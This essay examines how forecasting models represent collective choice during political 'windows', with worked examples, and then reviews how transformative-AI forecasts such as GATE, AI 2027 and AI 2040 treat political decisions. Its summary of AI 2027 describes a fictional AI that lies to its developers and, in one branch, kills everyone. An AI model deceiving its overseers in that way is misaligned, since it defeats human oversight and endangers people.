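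Capoccia and Kelemen recommend that historians reconstruct the options that actors considered and narrowly rejected, but the more vivid the reconstruction, the more likely the rejected option will seem. Hindsight has the opposite effect, because people who know how a crisis ended find it hard to imagine another ending. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Forecasters don't have hindsight, but vivid detail can still mislead them. A forecaster who writes five detailed stories about how a regime might fall, and none about how it might survive, should probably lower her estimate of the chance that it will fall.

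## How can a forecasting model include a window without tossing a coin?

A forecaster who expects a window in the next twenty years has to represent the point at which people choose. The easiest way is to draw a random number, which turns the window into a coin toss. There are at least four other ways, and they differ mainly in where the choice comes from.

### Five designs

| Design | Where the choice comes from | Effect of changing an action | Main weakness |
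|---|---|---|---|
| Random branch | A random draw | None, because the model contains no actions | Treats choice as luck |
| Hand-written scenarios | The writer | Whatever the writer thinks it would be | More vivid stories seem more likely |
| Structural model with windows | A rule based on incentives and information | Small in ordinary years, large in a window | Somebody has to measure openness |
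| Solved game | Each player's best response to the others | Every other player's response may change too | There may be several equilibria |
| Simulation with artificial or human players | Programmed rules, or the people playing | Anyone can rerun it and see | Depends on the rules, or on a few players |

Suppose 35 per cent of past openings ended in lasting change. A random branch gives each future opening the same chance. That forecast may be accurate on average, and an insurer who can't influence politics may need nothing more. But an organiser can't use it to find out whether better preparation would help her movement, because the model doesn't represent the movement.

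Hand-written scenarios do include actions. A writer can describe one future in which the opposition unites and another in which it splits, and may think of options that a modeller would miss. But the writer decides both what people do and what follows from it, so a scenario's result is no more reliable than the writer's judgement.

In a solved game, such as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the vote or Boix and Svolik's model of a rebellion, choices follow from payoffs. To solve a game, the forecaster also has to work out how everyone else would respond to a changed action, which is easy to forget when writing a story. But if a game has two equilibria and private signals don't remove one of them, a forecaster who gives each a probability of one half is still tossing a coin.

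Agent-based models, which simulate artificial players, can produce thousands of histories, but the players can only do what somebody programmed. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, call it an open problem to build agents whose behaviour nobody coded in advance. This matters for windows because people sometimes do things then that nobody would have listed as an option, as the French nobles did on the night of 4 August 1789. Human players can invent moves, but they risk much less than real politicians, and each game takes time. A small number of games also gives imprecise estimates. If players coordinate in seven games out of ten, a 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 35 to 93 per cent.

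Structural models can represent institutional change without windows. *Source-sink cooperation dynamics constrain institutional evolution in a group-structured society* (Hébert-Dufresne, Waring and colleagues, 2021) models groups that copy the institutions of more successful groups. Stronger institutions make cooperation spread faster but place a greater burden on the group. Cooperation also spreads to groups without institutions, which then have less reason to adopt any. A forecaster could use this model to study a policy by changing how much institutions burden the group. But change happens through continuous rates of copying, and no one in the model makes a decision that could matter more this year than next.

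### Multipath forecasting

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, has proposed a mixture of these designs called multipath forecasting. *A History of Possible Futures* (Turchin, Witoszek et al., 2018) compares it to ensemble weather forecasting, in which meteorologists run a model many times from slightly different starting points. Turchin and his colleagues want to estimate how likely upheaval becomes under given conditions and how likely each path out of it is, rather than predict when a particular revolution will happen.

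They plan to study how past crises began and ended, first in eight European and North American cases and then by collecting data on 200 societies. They will use the results to build models of individuals and whole societies, and finally check whether the models can "predict" past crises that weren't used to build them. The inputs include economic trends, environmental influences and collective decisions, so a forecaster could run the model with a decision made one way and then the other. They hope to explain, for example, why the strains of the 1920s and 1930s led to fascism in Germany and Italy but not in Norway or the United States.

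The testing is a weak point. Turchin and colleagues plan to keep correcting the model's errors on past cases until its likely paths match history, so a good match on those cases will prove little. They also set aside four cases from outside Europe, but four is very few. If each crisis could end in either of two ways, random guessing would get all four right one time in sixteen.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 190*, Turchin compares a society approaching a crisis to a ball rolling down a narrow valley. Once the crisis arrives, many paths become possible. He estimates that only 10 or 15 per cent of past crises ended with less bloodshed. One of his examples is Britain, which avoided the revolutions of 1848. Emigration and jobs in the empire reduced the number of surplus workers and frustrated members of the elite, which gave its leaders time to widen the vote and repeal the Corn Laws,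 which had kept food expensive.

Later data are consistent with the idea that crises can end in many ways. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, compared 168 crises from prehistory to post-industrial times. Consequences such as wars, epidemics and constitutional reforms were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable. But this unpredictability, like the scatter that Bae and colleagues measured, could come from choice, luck or unmeasured causes.

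Cases in which leaders seem to have prevented the worst could be more informative. *CRISES AVERTED* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examines the conditions and key decisions in four such cases, including early Republican Rome and nineteenth-century England and Russia. Averted crises leave few traces, as an article on Resilience points out, so the researchers used Turchin's own theory to find them. The theory attributes instability to falling living standards, competition among too many would-be leaders, and weak state finances. If it overestimates the danger in some society, researchers may credit reformers with preventing a disaster that would not have happened anyway.

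In *Multipath Forecasting* (2021), Turchin built a prototype and fitted it to American history from the early nineteenth century to the end of the twentieth, then ran it beyond 2020 with different policies. If the model is right, the difference between two such runs measures how much a policy can change the outcome, but not how likely anyone is to adopt it. In *The Structural-Demographic State of America* (2025), Turchin lists people's unpredictable actions and imperfect knowledge as separate sources of uncertainty. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain how people choose.

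The structural part is also disputed. In *Using AI to model future societal instability*, Zeng, Blank and Schroeder extended existing trends several decades ahead and disagreed with Turchin's forecasts of looming crisis in certain states. In *Futurology Needs to Focus on Measurable Variables, Causality and Social Structural Models* (2018), a reply to the original proposal, Lempert had already called for more attention to measurement and causes.

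### Building a window step by step

This example uses invented numbers. A reform movement and a government clash every year, and a forecaster wants to know whether the movement will win a lasting change within twenty years.

1. **Structural state.** The forecaster measures conditions such as the strength of the government and the share of the movement's members who must take part for it to succeed.
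2. **Window.** These conditions imply a 5 per cent chance each year that a window opens. The chance of at least one in twenty years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.
3. **Choice.** When a window opens, the movement either coordinates (A = +1) or fails to (A = −1). The forecaster predicts which by using a rule about incentives and information.
4. **Outcome.** The movement wins that year's clash with probability P = logistic(γA), which is 1 / (1 + e^(−γA)). The number γ measures how strongly the result depends on what the movement does.
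5. **Legacy.** The losing side soon reverses anything decided in a closed year. In the first window, the winner rewrites the rules and the result lasts, so later windows don't count.

For the third step, the forecaster could borrow Boix and Svolik's model of a rebellion. Suppose two-thirds of the members must join, and each joins if her private estimate of the possible gain is above 1.33 on a scale from 0 to 2. If the forecaster considers every value on that scale equally likely, she should give the movement a one in three chance of coordinating.

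For the fourth step, let γ be 0.2 in closed years and 3 in a window.

| | P without coordination | P with coordination | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed year (γ = 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Window (γ = 3) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A movement that will coordinate in the first window has a 0.64 × 0.95 = 0.61 chance of lasting change within twenty years, and one that won't has a 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.03 chance. The leverage of coordinating is the difference, 0.58. The forecaster puts the chance of coordination at one in three, so her overall forecast is 22 per cent.

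Chance still affects when the window opens and, to a small extent, who wins, but the members' decisions follow from what they stand to gain. The one-in-three probability reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about that gain. If she learned that it would be 1.5, her forecast would rise from 22 to 61 per cent. A random branch could also produce a forecast of 22 per cent, but nothing she learned about the movement would change it.

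In Soifer's terms, the window is a permissive condition, and whatever helps the movement coordinate is a productive one. In the formula, failing to coordinate is far worse in a window (0.05) than in a closed year (0.45), which makes sense only if somebody else is ready to take advantage of the window. If nobody is, the 0.05 should be higher.

Conditions can also limit what coordination achieves. The forecaster can add a term s for the movement's underlying strength, so that P = logistic(s + γA). If s is −2, a movement that coordinates in a window has a 73 per cent chance of winning instead of 95 per cent, and one that doesn't coordinate has a chance of less than 1 per cent.

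### Why would sensitivity rise?

So far the illustration has not explained why γ jumps from 0.2 to 3. Physics has a well-understood example of why sensitivity can rise. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) review it in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, among eleven kinds of abrupt or far-reaching change, from epidemics to energy systems. Each atom in a piece of iron acts like a tiny magnet that tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat jostles them out of line. As the iron cools towards a critical temperature, atoms line up over larger and larger distances, and the whole piece becomes very sensitive to a weak outside magnet.

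In the simplest version of this model, every atom responds to the average of all the others. The average alignment m, which runs from −1 to +1, settles where

m = tanh((m + h) / T)

Here h is the outside push, T is the temperature, and the critical temperature is 1. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1. At T = 2, a push of 0.01 moves m from 0 to 0.01. At T = 1.1, the same push moves it to almost 0.1. If the iron then cools to T = 0.5 while the push continues, m rises to about 0.96. The small push near the critical temperature therefore sets the direction of m, and reversing it after cooling takes an opposite push of about 0.27, which is about 27 times as large.

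This is a window without a coin toss, and people might behave similarly if they paid more attention to one another and less to their private concerns, as they may in a crisis. But people, unlike atoms, have plans and may hold back because they expect others to act. Krueger and colleagues also caution that properties don't always carry over between fields. In physics, "critical" refers to the sensitivity and the long-range alignment, and a critical change can be gradual and reversible. A forecaster should therefore estimate sensitivity and legacy separately, as the window model does.

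### Critical agency

Some researchers studying how societies might quickly move away from fossil fuels have tried to combine these ideas with deliberate action. *Criticality and critical agency in societal tipping processes towards sustainability* (Smith, Folke and colleagues, 2026) defines criticality as the likelihood that a society will tip, meaning that a small change will set off a large, self-reinforcing one. Critical agency is people's capacity to raise or lower that likelihood, or to influence which path follows.

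Smith and colleagues list five phases of critical agency, which fit the window model quite well. Activists who disrupt the current system, or weaken what keeps it in place, make a window more likely. Those who develop alternatives and build coalitions make coordination more likely once it opens. Triggering the change is the choice in step three, and reinforcing the new path creates the legacy. Smith and colleagues recognise that change can fail before it takes hold or afterwards, when a society slips back. The window model could include the second kind of failure by giving each victory a chance of lasting. If that chance were 70 per cent, the coordinating movement's chance of lasting change would fall from 61 to 43 per cent.

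Criticality is how likely a system is to tip, while leverage is how much an action would change that likelihood. A government that is about to fall whatever anyone does is highly critical, but no one has any leverage over its fall. Smith and colleagues often have both in mind, since they describe highly critical systems as sensitive to small interventions. A forecaster needs a separate number for each.

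The window model also helps compare kinds of preparation. Suppose the movement can double either the yearly chance of a window or its own chance of coordinating when one opens.

| | Lasting win within 20 years | Lasting loss | No window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Windows twice as likely each year (10%) | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| Coordination twice as likely (two in three) | 42% | 22% | 36% |

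Opening more windows helps the movement a little, but it helps the movement's opponents more, because the movement is still unready for two windows out of three. Smith and colleagues also advise great caution about deliberately raising criticality. They point out that people can use the same methods to undermine sustainability. They argue that the second Trump administration has probably raised the criticality of American politics by carrying out long-prepared plans to restructure the federal government, but consider it largely uncertain whether that will lead to lasting change or a backlash.

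### What to report

A single figure such as 22 per cent omits most of the information in the window model. The forecaster should at least report the probability of lasting change with coordination (61 per cent) and without it (3 per cent), along with the chance that the movement will coordinate. Readers who disagree with her estimate of that chance can then substitute their own.

She can also report leverage by year.

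| Year | Chance that the first window opens then | Leverage if it does | Leverage as seen from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.90 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 1.9% | 0.90 | 0.017 |
| Any of the 20 | 64% | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The last column is the chance that the first window opens in that year, multiplied by the leverage inside it. It falls over time because an earlier window is increasingly likely to have settled the matter. No single year looks important from today, but the year the first window opens will be extremely important to the people in it. A movement that waits until its leverage is obvious may have no time left to prepare.

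Third, the forecaster can report how much of the uncertainty comes from structure, from choice and from noise. Suppose she can't tell whether the yearly chance of a window is 2.5 or 10 per cent and thinks the two equally likely. The chance of a window within twenty years still averages 64 per cent. She then imagines learning the structure, then whether a window opens, and then what the movement does in it. At each step she works out how far the expected squared error of her forecast would fall. The fall at the first step is the part due to structure, and the fall at the last step is the part due to choice. The fall from learning whether a window opens counts as noise, as does any error that remains at the end.

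| Share of uncertainty | Movement has a one in three chance of coordinating | Movement has a 95% chance of coordinating |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4% | 20% |
| Choice | 67% | 10% |
| Noise | 29% | 70% |
| Leverage of coordinating | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In the right-hand column, choice contributes little uncertainty because the forecaster already knows fairly well what the movement will do, but choice has the same leverage as before. A forecaster who reports the shares without the leverage will therefore mislead people.

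The shares also depend on the order in which the forecaster imagines learning things. If she learned what the movement would do in a window before learning whether one would open, choice would account for 43 per cent of the uncertainty in the left-hand column instead of 67 per cent. No single split is correct, because the movement's decision matters only if a window opens. She should state the order she used or give results for several.

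### Telling a coin from a switch

As with the coin and the switch, records of outcomes alone can't show whether choice matters. The movement in the illustration wins in 35 per cent of windows, and a weighted coin could produce the same win rate.

A forecaster can also record what the groups did. If those that coordinated won 95 per cent of the time and the others won 5 per cent, a coin toss would be a poor explanation of the outcomes. But people like to join a winning side, so groups may find it easier to coordinate when they are going to win anyway. In that case, coordination would predict victory without causing it.

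To rule this out, researchers need something that changes whether a group coordinates but doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. Rain on the day of a planned rally might work. Suppose groups coordinate in 50 per cent of dry windows and 30 per cent of wet ones, and win in 50 per cent of dry windows and 32 per cent of wet ones. Rain has lowered coordination by 20 points and victories by 18, so the leverage of coordinating is 18/20, or 0.9. This works only if rain doesn't also keep the police away. The estimate also applies only to groups that bad weather can stop, and leverage might be different for more determined movements.

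### Too few windows

Even a perfect natural experiment needs many cases to detect an effect of this size. With twenty dry windows and twenty wet ones, the standard error of the 18-point difference is about 15 points, so researchers couldn't rule out that coordination has no effect. Reducing the error to 9 points would take around 115 windows, or about 2,300 years of history added up across countries if windows open in 5 per cent of years.

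Estimates of how often windows open are just as uncertain. If a country has had three windows in sixty years, the best estimate is 5 per cent a year, but a 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 14 per cent. The chance of at least one in the next twenty years could therefore be from 19 to 95 per cent.

Researchers can get more from scarce data by combining countries. A common method gives each country its own estimate but pulls extreme estimates towards the average, most strongly for the countries with the least data. Including near misses also helps. But data from other places and periods helps only if the causes were similar, and the declining accuracy of the Political Instability Task Force's model suggests that causes change. For most countries, the forecast should be a wide range.

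### Deciding afterwards what was open

To avoid hindsight bias, a forecaster can write down the rule for identifying windows first, apply it to every year, and then compare the flagged years with the rest. If the window model is right, coordination should raise the chance of winning by about 90 percentage points in flagged years and 10 in others. If the two increases are similar, the rule has failed.

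The rule also has to specify the kind of change. Smith and colleagues explain that a rumour spreads most easily through long-distance ties between loosely connected people. Behaviour that involves sacrifice or risk may need encouragement from several friends at once, so it can spread better in close-knit groups. A panic could therefore spread in a society where a strike would not.

The rule could use slow recovery, since many systems take longer to return to normal after a disturbance when they are close to tipping. Suppose half of any deviation in public support for a government remains after a month in stable times, and nine-tenths remains near a tipping point. With the same monthly shocks, the variance of support will be about four times as large near the tipping point. Ecologists have used such signs to study the collapse of lake ecosystems. Smith and colleagues note that historical surveys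 and voting records usually lack the detail these methods need, and that the signs are unreliable in systems that were never near a steady state.

Some windows may also open without warning. Krueger and colleagues describe a bundle of fibres under a growing load, a model with the same structure as Granovetter's crowd. When a fibre snaps, the others carry its share. If the fibres differ moderately in strength, increasingly large groups snap as collapse approaches, which gives some warning. If they are all alike, the bundle can fail at once with no earlier breakages. A population whose members would all join a revolt at about the same point might likewise look calm until the day the revolt started. And slow recovery can at best show that a system is close to tipping, not that anyone could steer it.

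### When people read the forecast

A forecast about a movement, unlike one about iron, may affect its subject, because both members and enemies may respond to it. Suppose members join only if they expect the movement to coordinate, and they trust a well-known forecaster. If she publishes a probability of at least 0.5, they coordinate with probability 0.9. If she publishes a lower one, they coordinate with probability 0.1. She can't use the evidence to choose between forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1, because either would be accurate if she published it. She is therefore a player in the game, and her leverage over whether the movement coordinates is 0.8, the difference between the two probabilities.

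Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose the government reads forecasts too, and cracks down harder the more likely coordination seems. If publishing a probability f makes the true probability 0.8 − 0.6f, a forecast of 80 per cent would lower the true chance to 32 per cent. Only a forecast of 50 per cent would be accurate once published. The danger is realistic, since Smith and colleagues report that a backlash can begin as soon as the potential for change becomes visible.

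If the forecaster knows how people will respond, she can look for a forecast that remains true once published. At least one exists if the response varies smoothly with the forecast, though there may be several. She will rarely know the response that well, so it is more practical to publish probabilities conditional on action, such as 61 per cent with coordination and 3 per cent without. Readers' decisions about whether to take part don't make these wrong, although a government that prepares for the window might. She can also leave a sealed forecast with someone trustworthy, so that others can check her judgement later without the forecast having influenced anyone.

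Conditional forecasts can also influence the events they predict. A forecast that coordination would raise a movement's chances from 3 to 61 per cent gives its members a reason to coordinate and the government a reason to arrest the organisers before they can do so.

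## How do forecasts of transformative AI treat collective choice?

Transformative AI usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters mostly try to predict when companies could build it. To predict when companies will build it, forecasters also have to make assumptions about whether governments, companies or voters will slow its development.

### Where choice enters four forecasts

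Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of automation. Investment in computing power and research lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and funds more investment. A single imaginary planner decides how much the world saves and how to divide its investment, aiming to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. The planner never faces a collective action problem, because there is nobody else to coordinate with. Epoch AI lists the lack of competing companies as a significant limitation, since real companies may hurry or delay a product in response to rivals.

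A user of GATE can cap the size of training runs, tax chips or subsidise research, and see how the results change. This estimates a policy's effect, but not the chance that anyone will adopt it.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates when AI will automate coding, then when it will automate the rest of AI research, and then how quickly it will improve itself. The group runs many simulations with different parameter values, only some of which come from data. The spread of results reflects uncertainty about technology but not about politics.

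Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention. Its documentation implied that they did, but some members assumed they did not. The group then decided that every forecast would assume development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". This is clearer, but the forecasts now describe only one possible future and don't include the probability that it will happen.

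A simple version of the group's method shows how a forecast could include collective choice. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made engineers at the leading companies code twice as fast, that the gain over their unaided speed doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding would be equivalent to making them 20 times as fast. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Suppose governments agreed after six months to measures that made each later doubling take ten months. Full automation would then take about three years in total. The ten-month figure is invented. The group's full model could provide an estimate instead, because it can simulate cuts in computing power, but someone would still have to judge how likely an agreement was.

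*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The post also called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This does not contradict the forecast, which is conditional, so a pause would not make it wrong.

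The same group's scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, confines political choice to a single decision. Researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, find that their best AI has been lying to them. The evidence is frightening but inconclusive, and China is only a few months behind. Company leaders and defence officials must decide whether to slow down, which would mean losing a lot of power. If they race on, AI eventually kills everyone. If they slow down, outside researchers help build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee, which uses its power largely for good.

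The decision matters so much in this story because the authors wrote it that way. They found the second ending harder to write, since they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation, so it is weak evidence that slowing down would work. They also settled in advance many things that people might have chosen differently. Before the branch, Chinese overtures about arms control lead nowhere, and the White House placates the public with job training and unemployment insurance. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the same group, gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind. One company's decision to slow down would presumably matter much less there, since a rival would soon take the lead.

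When the group checked AI 2027 in August 2026, it judged that AI was progressing 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. The scenario's biggest error was about how much public attention AI would receive. It also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects, which apparently had not happened. Two errors are too few to show that politics is harder to forecast than technology, and the group suspects it chose a poor measure of attention.

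The group's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, comes closest to a conditional forecast of collective action. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 if the American and Chinese governments act decisively. *AI 2040* calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction" and gives no probability that the governments will act. Axios' *First look* (2026) listed obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. One reader objected that the scenario rests on an unstated assumption that political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The 2030 baseline also seems late compared with the group's own November forecast.

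| Forecast | Fixed | Random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | The order in which AI takes over tasks | How much computing power automation needs (optional) | The planner's investments; the user's caps, taxes and subsidies |
| AI Futures Model | No deliberate slowdown | Parameter values | Nothing, unless the user cuts computing power |
| AI 2027 | Everything before the branch | Nothing | Whether OpenBrain slows down |
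| AI 2040 | Superintelligence in 2030 if governments don't act | Nothing | American and Chinese action |

None of the four estimates how likely people are to coordinate.

### Is the future of AI already written?

Leaving politics out of a forecast would matter little if people couldn't change the outcome. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley. They work at Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement for engineers.

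Their argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody usually takes the next step quickly, and often several people do. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Separate societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separate from the Old World for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, currency, street grids and a professional army.

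These cases are good evidence that individual inventors have little leverage over whether an invention appears. Without Bell, the world would still have had telephones. But people acting together can have leverage that none of them has alone, as when fifty thousand residents bring down the dictator by going to the square. The cases are weak evidence about that kind of leverage, because nobody was trying to organise a worldwide agreement against telephones.

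Attempts to restrict technology are more relevant. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, American controls on encryption collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues explain the apparent exceptions by arguing that a technology is unstoppable only if its advantages are quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable. On their account, countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and they could do without human cloning because its competitive benefits would take decades to appear.

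These conditions are plausible, but they leave few cases to test the theory on. Nuclear weapons are the main one, and they fit only partly. Several countries built large arsenals, but many others that could have built the bomb did not, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had.

Barnett and colleagues also accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology. This is a large concession, because a delay of a few years could determine whether researchers learn to control advanced AI before companies build it, or which government has it first. The long-term outcome could therefore be very different even if the same technologies are eventually invented.

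Other replies attack different parts of the argument. Drago's *Technocalvinism* argues that people can still influence which technologies come first. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the essay ignores how agency could change, since humanity is poorly coordinated now but might not stay that way. *Water Above the Ocean* agrees that technology largely shapes societies, but points out that Barnett and colleagues offer almost no argument that full automation will turn out well.

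### Who chooses the direction?

Daron Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson dispute the idea of a single path in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that the people with the power to set priorities decide which technologies a society develops, which affects who gains. In the early decades of Britain's industrial revolution, textile machines raised output while most workers' wages barely grew. Wages rose later, after new industries such as the railways created more jobs and workers gained more political power. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to steer AI towards tools that make workers more useful, for example by changing taxes that favour machines over labour.

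Barnett and colleagues answer this kind of proposal with the example of cleaning a room. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to push it, but a factory could build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms without human help. They therefore expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them in the long run, even if the assistive kind comes first.

The disagreement partly depends on how close the alternatives are. Acemoglu and Johnson's hopeful example is renewable energy, where public pressure and subsidies helped make wind and solar power cheap. But wind power can substitute for coal, so even Barnett and colleagues would expect policy to matter there. Acemoglu and Johnson's case is strongest for the years when assisting workers and replacing them are similarly profitable. GATE can't represent such a choice, because incentives in the model affect how soon AI takes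 over tasks but not the order in which it does so.

### A future that nobody chose

People may also end up with an outcome they could have avoided only by acting together. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and less well nourished than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers won the fights over land. Others had to move, die or take up farming. Stone Age humanity had no way to agree to refuse farming.

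Assadi identifies three things that could prevent such a future:

- **World government.** It could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but unwanted.
- **Strong coordination between states.** They could agree to the same bans and keep to them.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** A society that is easy to defend can ignore what its competitors do.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when there is no world government, strong coordination or strong defensive advantage, its probability is at least the chance that all three are absent. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of a world government, a 40 per cent chance of strong coordination if there isn't one, and a 30 per cent chance of strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 25 per cent. Assadi argues, without defending particular numbers,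 that anyone who dismisses the possibility of an evolutionary future must be very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

Barnett and colleagues use restrictions on nuclear power to show that people can give up only what they can replace. Assadi sees them as one sign that modern societies can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. He suspects that this freedom is temporary, because competition may eliminate such practices if technological progress slows. In his view, technology has so far been changing too quickly for that to happen.

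### Would the effects last?

The effects of a choice about AI might also fade, just as a constitutional choice loses influence when the rules keep changing. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill replies to the objection that, short of human extinction, the effects of anything people do now will eventually "wash out". To answer it, he has to show that some effects could easily have been different, will last for a meaningful share of civilisation's future, and will predictably make that future better or worse.

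MacAskill thinks past societies kept changing partly because rulers died, could not control their successors' values, and faced new inventions and foreign rivals. Advanced AI could remove all of these causes of change. For example, a dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. The government could reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted from its goals. Rulers could also live indefinitely, as software or through medicine, and design new beings to share their values. Settling space might make the distribution of power permanent if star systems are easy to defend.

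None of this technology has to exist at the time of the crucial choice, because rulers who can hold power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a regime's first stage lasts ten years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling in each stage. After seven stages, or 1,270 years, it has a 70 per cent chance of still being in power. With a 5 per cent chance of falling every decade instead, its chance of lasting that long would be about 0.15 per cent.

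The wash-out objection therefore fails if the risk of losing power keeps shrinking. MacAskill thinks this is reasonably likely, and expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-run future will be. His case that people can tell in advance which choices will improve the future is weaker. His example of the American founders, who hoped their values would last, covers only 250 years so far.

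He also argues that extinction is less of a special case than it seems. If humans died out, another species or aliens might eventually settle this part of the universe, so someone who works to prevent extinction is also judging that a human future would be better than theirs.

The conditions that would let humanity escape Assadi's evolutionary future could also, according to MacAskill, make an outcome permanent. A world government could stop harmful competition, but it could also entrench a dictator. An AI-enforced treaty could keep a good bargain or a bad one in place.

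### Late 2026

Several events in late 2026 could be signs of an opening for collective action. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). In the November midterms, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November.

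Weak rules, ambiguous information and evenly matched forces can each make a period more open. The rules between the two countries look weak. After the Shenzhen talks, Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America (November 2026) did not find it in any written statement from the talks.

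An American bill still needs Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to become law. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by Transformer in November 2026, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races.

Information is ambiguous too. On 5 November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times (凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026, a Chinese news report). METR guessed that AI might now account for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. It also concluded that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes reactions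 ranging from scepticism to a call by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for a pause.

People can disagree about the technology and still know what their rivals will do. Mutual uncertainty would require company leaders and officials to be unsure whether others would slow down if they themselves did. Private interviews could test this better than public statements.

It is also unclear whether the forces are evenly matched. Democrats have a comfortable majority in Congress but face a president who can veto their bills. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, which could make China more eager for a deal and the United States less eager.

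| | Would count for an open window | Would count against one |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A written US–China draft with limits and inspections, which either leader could still reject | Talks that produce only general statements, or a law that already settles the matter |
| Information | Leaders who privately say they would slow down if their rivals did | Leaders who would race whatever their rivals did |
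| Forces | A bill whose fate depends on a few undecided votes | A certain veto that Congress can't override |
| Effect of choices | Companies change their training plans after a political decision | Progress continues at the same pace whatever governments decide |

Public concern alone is weak evidence because it may fade, and because people who want change may still be unable to coordinate. The last row matters most because the other three could all look favourable even if nobody's choice had any real effect.

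### A question that separates structure from choice

A forecaster could ask whether, by 31 December 2029, any AI model will score at least 30 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model had scored by 30 June 2027. The index combines results from many tests. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the best score was rising by 15 points a year. At that pace, it would rise by about 38 points over the two and a half years, and the answer would be yes. At half that pace, it would rise by about 19 points, and the answer would be no.

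The question would have three conditions:

1. **Shared starting point.** By 30 June 2027, both governments have confirmed that they are negotiating a written limit on training advanced AI, with inspections. Otherwise the question is void.
2. **Structure.** The best score either did or did not rise by more than 20 points in the year to 30 June 2027.
3. **Choice.** The two governments either do or do not sign the limit by 31 December 2027.

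Forecasters would give a probability of yes for each of the four combinations of structure and choice. These invented answers show how two forecasters might differ.

| | Determinist: signed | Determinist: not signed | Believer in choice: signed | Believer in choice: not signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress before mid-2027 | 75% | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| Faster progress before mid-2027 | 95% | 97% | 40% | 97% |

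The determinist's answer depends mostly on the row, while the believer in choice expects signing to lower the probability by more than 50 percentage points in either row.

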